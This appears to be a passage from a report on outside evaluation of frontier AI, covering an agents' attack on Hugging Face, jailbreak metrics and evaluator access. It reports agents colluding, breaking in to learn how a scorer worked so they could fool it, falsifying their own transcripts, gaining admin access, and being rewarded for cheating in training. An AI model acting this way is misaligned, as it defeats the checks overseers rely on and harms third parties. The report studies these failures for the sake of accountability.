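In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. News outlets, including The Decoder, repeated this explanation. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), changed the public account in several ways.

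The most important change concerns the agents' motive. Within hours of making contact with one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

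A developer can guard answers better if agents try to steal them, but if agents try to hide how they got an answer, the developer also has to protect the records it uses to supervise them.

The investigation also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, but METR showed how far the cooperation went. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own task to run experiments that might help the group. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but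 most of those active on the board joined it anyway.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while running another, or the transcript showed a false result. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. There were only a few signs of attempts to deceive people, such as a harmful change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled as routine diagnostics.

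OpenAI gives a more reassuring account of the falsified records, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts may be true if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking the report's claims. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's monitors would have seen a true record, though another round of questions might have settled this.

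OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ in emphasis when discussing the motive for the attack. The technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says, as METR does, that most of the agents already had the correct flag. OpenAI says the outside investigation informed its own analysis, so it may have learned this from METR or reached the same conclusion independently.

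### The terms of METR's investigation

METR sent two people, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt joined them under a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, in line with METR's usual terms, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its response had worked. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events, but the outsiders' remit did not allow them to check that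 description.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. They state that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented. They admit that they made some drafting decisions partly because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their findings.

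The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data, and the first set was far from complete. To check it, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied roughly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With these, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board. They discovered the falsified records only after receiving the extra transcripts, on their third visit.

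OpenAI deserves credit for twice inviting the team back. But if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public report would have relied on less than half of the evidence. The investigators kept asking what was missing, which was as useful as any skill they had in reading transcripts.

They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators say they could not be sure of detecting deliberate lies by the model. They could not question the research model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had locked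 it away after the incident.

### What only OpenAI could find out

OpenAI itself published the most embarrassing facts about its supervision. It disclosed that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that staff had let the test continue in June. It also described how agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters on 19 July, after the period METR studied.

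OpenAI could also look for the origins of the behaviour, which the outsiders could not. It reviewed records from the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

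The company's analysts also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. To establish this, they needed the results of many earlier tests, which an outside team would have had to request from OpenAI.

Some gaps remained even with two reports. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR does describe the instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other route.

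Insiders could also respond faster. On 20 July OpenAI's staff stopped the tests that were still running, closed the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. METR reached its agreement with the company nine days later. No outside investigator could have contained the agents on 20 July without already being inside the company. But OpenAI's staff were not the first to detect the break-in, since Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access a week earlier.

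### Comparing one developer with another

A developer can see its own failures in detail but usually knows little about its rivals'. An outside tester who works with several companies can find out whether a fault is common across the industry or specific to one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* collects dozens of incidents from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

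OpenAI and Anthropic showed in summer 2025 that models from different companies can be compared. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. OpenAI found that two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Its own reasoning models answered more often, but also gave more false answers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated harmful requests. It also judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models.

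Anthropic published a result that favoured a competitor, which suggests the exercise was more than advertising. But each company chose the tests it ran on the other's models and knew its own models much better. OpenAI warned that the results were not an exact like-for-like comparison. A neutral tester could apply the same test to both companies' models and would not be selling a rival product.

Even for a neutral tester, comparing models fairly can be hard, because two models may need different tools or instructions to perform at their best. If the tester gives them identical conditions, the result may favour the model that those conditions suit. Adapting the conditions to each model makes the comparison depend on how well the tester adapts them. AISI lists as an open question how much effort testers with limited time should spend on each model, a decision that affects how far they can compare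 the scores.

Companies also have reason to worry about a tester who visits their competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the outside team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. METR's investigators similarly worked on site at OpenAI, which removed details of how it had trained the research model. An in-house team still exposes fewer secrets, but then nobody else can compare that company's evidence with its rivals'.

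### Why the public might believe an outsider

Brundage and colleagues conclude that users, investors, insurers and policymakers need independent experts who can read confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Publishing all the evidence would not solve the problem of trust, because some details of a safeguard would help attackers, others are trade secrets, and most readers could not interpret them. AISI likewise argues that findings from outsiders will often carry more legitimacy because outsiders have no conflict of interest, including over which risks to test.

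The METR investigation partly supports the case for independent testing. The investigators explained who had chosen the questions, what data they lacked and how their own analysis might be wrong, so readers can decide how much weight to give the findings. When a company investigates itself, outsiders usually can't tell what it left out.

But people may also trust an outside report more than they should. A reader who hears only that independent experts investigated OpenAI may assume that they examined its safeguards and management, which the agreement excluded. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this kind of misunderstanding with the AI Assurance Levels, a graded scale that would show how much an auditor had been able to verify. AISI has warned that the science was too immature for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. That warning is from the institute's early days, but METR's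 difficulties in 2026 show that even a well-documented incident can leave skilled outsiders unsure of important facts.

### Sharing a small number of experts

Few people can judge both whether a model's advice on viruses would work in a laboratory and whether a filter would stop a determined user from getting it. If developers each hired their own team for every such subject, they would compete for the same people and repeat much of the same work. An outside group can build a test once and use it on many models. EquiStamp's Chris Canal priced the hacking benchmark at $1 million to $2 million, which would come to $200,000 to $400,000 each if five developers split it equally.

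Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditing organisations subcontract to one another or form consortia when none of them has all the necessary skills. A biology specialist could then contribute to audits of several developers without also having to learn information security or corporate governance. AISI shares some of its work by publishing Inspect, the software it uses to build and run tests.

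The main objection is that the same scarcity limits what outsiders can do. METR's team of three had to investigate an incident involving 1,200 agents. Independent organisations that recruit experts from developers may also weaken the teams that test models every day. Brundage and colleagues say that the number of auditors needs to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, but these two aims conflict while experienced people are hard to find. In the near future, sharing experts makes more sense for difficult subjects and high-risk models than for routine tests.

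### Adding to internal teams, and the place of commercial firms

These arguments support using outside testers alongside internal teams, not in place of them. METR needed OpenAI's staff to extract the data and explain it, and the investigators spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. AISI describes independent tests as a complement to developers' own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims, which assumes that the companies have run tests to support those claims.

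A developer could hand over the final check on its own claims. Its staff would keep testing each version, watching for warnings and stopping dangerous experiments. Independent testers would repeat the most important tests, attack the safeguards in ways they chose themselves, and investigate serious accidents. They would need the freedom to look for evidence that the developer had not thought to give them, as METR did when it questioned the first set of transcripts.

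Brundage and colleagues want both commercial and nonprofit auditors to do this work, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff and flexibility. A commercial firm's main advantage is that developers can buy its time when they need it, for instance by paying Gray Swan to repeat its attacks on each new version of a model. A firm can also raise money from investors to hire people before there is demand for their work, which was part of Apollo's reason for giving up its nonprofit status.

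Nonprofits and public institutes have less reason to schedule their work around a client's launch date. METR considers its own research aims when choosing projects, and AISI concentrates on severe risks and on subjects where the government has special expertise. A developer that wants someone to attack a new filter every week may get faster service from a commercial firm. But that firm would be in a more awkward position if it had to investigate the developer after an accident, because an unwelcome report could lose it the next contract.

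## How is a safeguard tested, and what counts as passing?

A red-teaming firm can report how often its attacks worked, how many hours its experts needed to find a successful one, and how much of the risk its testing covered. It can also report how many harmless requests the safeguard refused, and how many attacks a monitor caught at a given rate of false alarms. Each of these measures is incomplete. Someone also has to set a pass mark, and two reasonable pass marks can lead to opposite verdicts on the same results.

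### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which testers get past a safeguard. Before measuring it, testers have to decide what counts as a success and how many tries to allow for each request.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. The simplest counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. Another used a language model to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one kind of attack, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96% and the language model gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 only restated the request, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

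A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of tries behind it. The researchers sent one model the 50 requests without any attack. When they sent each request once, they recorded no successes. When they sent each one 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. These were old, weak models, and nobody had checked the judge independently, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

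Automatic scorers also make mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that seemed to produce many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching scorers recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 50 out of 1,000 attacks work, such a scorer would count 45 of them and add 285 false ones, giving an apparent success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%.

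Other scorers err in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of leading models and compared its automatic scoring with human judgements of 600 answers. The scoring counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. The study's published counts of successful attacks are therefore probably too low.

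Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that two success rates must measure comparable things, and measure them accurately, before anyone can draw conclusions from the difference. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Similarly, a developer cannot show that its new filter is better by citing a lower rate from a firm that used requests that were easier to block, fewer tries or a different scorer.

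### Expert hours

The time skilled testers need to break a system can separate a strong safeguard from a weak one, whereas a success rate may not if they eventually break every system. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

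A single figure for a whole model can hide large differences between its safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed to break safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that a model's scores on capability tests barely predict how well it resists attack, so a developer can't assume a more capable model will be harder to break.

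The number of hours testers log depends on who they are and how they keep time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's filters in which participants reported their own hours. Timm and colleagues showed how much skill matters by trying 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's produced 385 and 231.

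Timm and colleagues also measure effort in dollars. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search with their software cost, on average, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. These estimates are useful for comparing models, but an attacker without the same software would face different costs.

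The hours or dollars needed to find an attack don't measure how easily other people can repeat it. An expert may need seven hours to break a safeguard and then post the method online, where others can copy it in minutes.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much of the risk the tests examine. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Their attack techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, and they tried 1,500 of these combinations. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because these cost much more to run.

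The choice of subjects to test can change the conclusion. Ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none did on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. A firm hired to test only biology would have reported a clear improvement.

Testers cannot calculate what share of all possible attacks they have covered, because nobody has the full list, so they can only report how much of their own list they tried. They may also cover a subject thinly. AISI wrote in its early account of its methods that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once. It had also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a weak result in one area was little evidence that the model would be weak in others.

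### Wrongful refusals

Testers measure how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests as well as how often it stops attacks, because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attack but make the model unusable.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) shows how a developer can make a safeguard more restrictive without making it noticeably safer. The safeguard was a set of written rules, some of which told the model to be helpful if it detected no sign of an attack. When the researchers removed or reworded those rules, refusals of harmless tasks rose by 4 to 28 percentage points on the four models they tested, with no significant change in unsafe behaviour. They ran each test only once, so they could have missed a small safety benefit.

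A safeguard's wrongful refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. Most safeguards will allow a request for a soup recipe, but a vaccine researcher or someone defending a computer network may ask questions that look much like an attacker's. A test made up of easy requests will not show how often the safeguard refuses these people. Experts may also disagree about which requests are harmless. In the FAR.AI tests, two experts reviewed each of the more technical requests, and they agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has industrial uses.

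### A monitor's alarms

A monitor reads a model's conversations or actions and flags suspicious ones. It can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so testers compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate. For example, they might measure the share of attacks each monitor catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

Even a good score can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its monitor catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor will flag 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its alarms will be genuine. *Agentic Security* gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

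share of alarms that are genuine = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of conversations that are attacks, η is the detection rate and φ is the false-alarm rate. A firm can measure η and φ in a test, but π depends on who uses the product. The developer needs all three to work out how many alarm reviewers it must employ.

The detection rate also doesn't measure how people respond to an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff followed up a genuine alert about agents in a hacking test and let the test continue.

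### How dangerous is the model without its safeguards?

How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on what the model could do without it. Developers and evaluators therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

AISI starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a model's ability could lead to harm, such as coding skill helping someone attack critical infrastructure. It aims to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would cross it. Testing the harmful act may be too dangerous, so evaluators use a substitute and ask experts whether it reflects the real danger. A test for risks from novices should use the kind of questions novices ask. Evaluators can also compare people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. This comparison helps them decide what score on a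 cheaper automated test should cause concern.

These tests depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators may reword instructions, give the model tools, train it further for the task or get around its safeguards. If they do too little, a dangerous model may appear below the threshold, and its developer may see no need for a stronger safeguard. In its playbook for evaluators, OpenAI recommends also considering the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds only once in 50 attempts could still be dangerous if each attempt costs a few cents.

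Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they adjust their instructions until it does well on particular questions and then report its score on those questions. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (government bodies in nine countries and the European Union), suggests dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators use a handful to explore, typically 70–80% to refine their methods, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance does not cover red-teaming or safeguard testing, where the testers' effort matters just as much. OpenAI says a safeguard test should match the attacker it is meant to represent. Testers who put in too little effort may miss a serious attack, and testers with an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate the danger.

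### From test results to a safety case

A safety case connects test evidence to a claim about a particular use of the system. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model to the public will not give untrained people meaningful help with biological weapons. The developer could argue that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, that a monitor detects people who keep trying, and that staff suspend those people's accounts before they learn enough to cause harm. Attack success rates would support the claim about the filter, detection rates the claim about the monitor, and timed exercises the claim about the staff.

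When a developer sets out its argument this way, a reviewer can look for the weakest step. If the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of attacks, a claim that only 1% get past both holds only if the two fail independently. If both rely on similar models, an attack that gets past one may well get past the other, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a single test result can contribute to a safety case. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its evidence supports, but has not worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence.

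Under FAR.AI's minimum standard, which is less demanding than a safety case, a model should resist common attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails is clearly behind the best current practice, but passing does not guarantee security. A buyer could therefore use the standard to rule out a weak product, but would need other evidence to conclude that a product was safe.

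### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a firm attacks a safeguard 300 times and never succeeds. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success. The probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, and less often if *p* were higher. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than about 1%.

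For *n* attempts without a success, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a more cautious version that would give about 1.2% for 300 such attempts.

Now suppose the developer's criterion is that attacks succeed in no more than 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the safeguard passes.

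A second criterion might require, again with 95% confidence, that an attacker who tries 100 times has at most a 5% chance of getting through. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so the safeguard fails by a wide margin. The true success rate may be far below 1%, but 300 attempts are too few to rule out a risk that high.

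To meet the second criterion, the firm has to show that the success rate per try is at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.051%. That takes about 5,840 attempts without a success. The table shows how the requirement grows with the number of tries the attacker makes, if total risk must stay at or below 5%.

| Attacker's tries | Highest acceptable success rate per try | Attempts needed without a success |
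|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | About 60 |
| 10 | 0.51% | About 580 |
| 100 | 0.051% | About 5,840 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | About 58,400 |

The developer could pass or fail the same safeguard on the same 300 results, depending on which criterion it chose. The first criterion may be enough if a successful attack produces a rude joke. If an attack could produce instructions for a weapon, the developer should care about the chance that a persistent attacker ever succeeds.

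This kind of testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take almost 300,000 tests without a failure. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's study has 2,100 questions. A developer that needs a rate that low will have to rely partly on other evidence.

### Why real attempts are not independent

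Testers often write a few basic requests and then vary the wording. If a safeguard blocks one version, it will probably block similar ones, so each new version provides less information than a different request would. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each basic request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation weakens the evidence that the safeguard works.

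Human testers also learn as they go. In Kaur's view, an expert who makes 100 attempts, changing each one in response to the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial would require a different person, who knew nothing about the first trial, to repeat the whole exercise from the start. A firm that reports one such session as 100 independent attempts is exaggerating its evidence.

If each attempt to get past a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers' attempts are not independent, so the risk can be higher or lower than this. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each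 refusal may do better than 63%, and one who gets a working method from a friend may succeed on the first try. The developer can also reduce the risk by suspending an account long before its hundredth suspicious request.

Defences that pass their developers' own tests can still fail when outside testers adapt their attacks to them. Timm and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may work where fixed ones stop making progress.

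A skilled team's failure to break a safeguard can be very informative. Kaur imagines a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of fixed prompts and a safe one to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to provide as much evidence. But if the team broke 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

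A client needs to know how well a red team performs against a model with a known weakness. Kaur says developers routinely have such models for comparison but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### The limits of the science in 2026

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would with real users. Evaluation awareness could undermine that assumption, because a model that recognises a red-teaming exercise may refuse more carefully than it would with a real attacker, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

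Apollo Research could detect GPT-5.5's awareness of being tested by reading the model's written reasoning. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers measuring this unwritten awareness an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any awareness they observe and to discuss how it could affect their results.

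Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. This is somewhat reassuring, because such a goal could give a model a reason to behave well in every test and wait for a better opportunity to pursue it. But even without a long-term plan, a model's awareness that it is being tested may distort the result, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure precisely how well a safeguard works.

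Test results may not carry over to ordinary use even if the model does not detect the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 questions from real users. By one measure, the test prompts were more than three times as similar in wording to one another as to the users' questions. This does not show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, because the users' questions came from ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, and without one, testers have to guess how well their prompts represent them.

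The problem grows when models work as agents. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the result. Timm and colleagues avoided some of this variation by sending their requests directly to each model rather than setting any up as agents. But the two models that resisted all their attacks might do worse as agents that read web pages and run programs.

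Small differences in set-up can also affect the results. The FAR.AI tests mostly used high reasoning settings, which make a model work through a problem for longer before it answers and generally make it harder to jailbreak. A customer who chooses a faster, cheaper setting may get weaker protection than the tests suggest. The company that hosts a model can also affect its performance, for example by running a compressed version. Evaluators should name the exact version, settings and host they tested, and repeat the important tests when any of these changes.

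Despite these problems, Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations provide some of the best evidence the industry has about safety. Testers can show that a safeguard fails by producing one attack that works. Showing that a safeguard will hold is much harder, because testers have to argue that the attacks they did not try would fail too.

### Which parts of a criterion are technical?

Some parts of a criterion can be checked against evidence. Researchers can find out how often a scorer makes mistakes, how closely the results of similar prompts are related, and how many attempts without a safeguard failure would support a stated limit on the failure rate. A developer that gets these wrong has made a technical error, whatever its views on risk.

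Evidence cannot settle how much risk is tolerable. Someone has to decide whether a 5% chance that a persistent attacker gets through is acceptable, and how many legitimate researchers a filter may turn away to reduce that chance. Choosing 95% confidence is also a judgement, because a more cautious person could ask for 99%, which requires more tests.

Many choices about what counts as passing mix technical and value judgments. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. The technical reason for such a high threshold is to keep a few badly written requests from changing the verdict. But an attack that worked on 70% of the requests about biological weapons would not count as universal, and many people would still find it alarming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a different threshold, counting an answer as a success if it scores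 at least half as well as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

The number of tries in the worked example also depends on both evidence and judgment. A developer can study its records to see how many times attackers try before they give up or lose their accounts, but it still has to decide whether to protect against the typical attacker or the most determined one.

Kaur shows how to calculate the number of tests needed from a judgement about harm. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that before testing the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the results would have to raise the odds that the model is safe to 100 to 1. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and a safe one to half as many, that takes 915 tests with no harmful answers. If the regulator thinks releasing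 an unsafe model would be only 10 times as bad, it takes 458. If both harm rates are 100 times lower, a regulator who thinks it 100 times as bad needs about 92,000.

A statistician can check this arithmetic but has no special authority to decide whether the cost ratio should be 10 or 100. Whoever decides, outsiders need the ratio and the raw counts to check the result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and tests.

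## How much access, time and freedom to publish do outside evaluators get?

Before an outside evaluator starts work, it and the developer agree on how much of the model it may examine, for how long, and what it may publish. These terms limit what readers can conclude from the results. Failing to break a safeguard in four days is weaker evidence that the safeguard works than failing in four months. If an evaluator finds a serious fault but may not publish it, it can inform only the developer. Researchers and evaluators have proposed several standards for judging these terms, and the agreements of 2026 meet some much better than others.

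### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for testing abilities such as hacking or weapons design. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

At Access Level 1, evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers and written reasoning, but cannot look inside it. The developer also gives them versions saved during training, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and a way to turn the filters off. The developer tells them which sensitive topics the training data covered, which safeguards the product has, and how well those safeguards performed in its own tests. Evaluators can report a dangerous ability with confidence if they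 find one, but finding none gives only basic assurance, because they have sampled a tiny part of what people might ask. Charnock and colleagues think this level may suit minor updates and low-risk models.

At Access Level 2, evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. The probabilities help evaluators measure rare failures. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with a particular sentence once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 300 times has a 97% chance of never seeing that sentence, but can use the probabilities to calculate how likely it is. The evaluator still has to think of the right sentence to check, since a harmful answer could begin in many ways. Charnock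 and colleagues recommend this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and say that frontier developers could provide it today.

Access Level 3 is "white-box" access. Evaluators can read and change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through its layers as it works) and can test its filters separately. They also receive the developer's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, so they can check the developer's published results against its records. They can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which its answers alone may not reveal. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to support the most accurate conclusions, but the evidence comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

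One kind of access often cannot replace another. An evaluator with only black-box access to a model may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even after reading all the training data. Similarly, thousands of pages of internal documents are of little use to an evaluator who has a week to read them.

Levels 1 and 2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, the period that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Level 3 requires more. Even the lowest level gives evaluators more time than they commonly get. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that in so little time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went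 wrong.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons to limit access. A skilled evaluator could use a model's token probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct part of the model. A malicious evaluator could ask a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack.

Outside testing also takes engineering time from the developer and can delay a release. A model may change so much in the 20 business days before launch that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one released.

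Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can reduce most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can run many of the deeper tests through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises. The developer can log every file an evaluator opens and issue accounts that expire automatically. Financial regulators and drug inspectors already examine confidential records under similar precautions.

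This addresses the worry about theft well, but it does less to reduce delay. Some of the technical remedies are also immature. For example, a secure enclave lets two parties run a test in a sealed computing environment without seeing each other's secrets, but the versions Charnock and colleagues describe still require everyone to be online at the same time.

### How far to trust a conclusion about a company

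An evaluator may know one model well without knowing how its developer decides what to release. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore grade how much confidence a reader can place in an audit of a company's safety and security.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. They might conclude that a filter resisted their attacks, assuming the company gave them the right version and accurate documents. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company, so they could comment on whether its safety practices work as it claims. At AAL-3, they would leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to change their conclusion.

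Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level practiced in January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think anyone can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates why, since the first data METR received left out most of the relevant activity. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to prove that nothing important was missing from the data.

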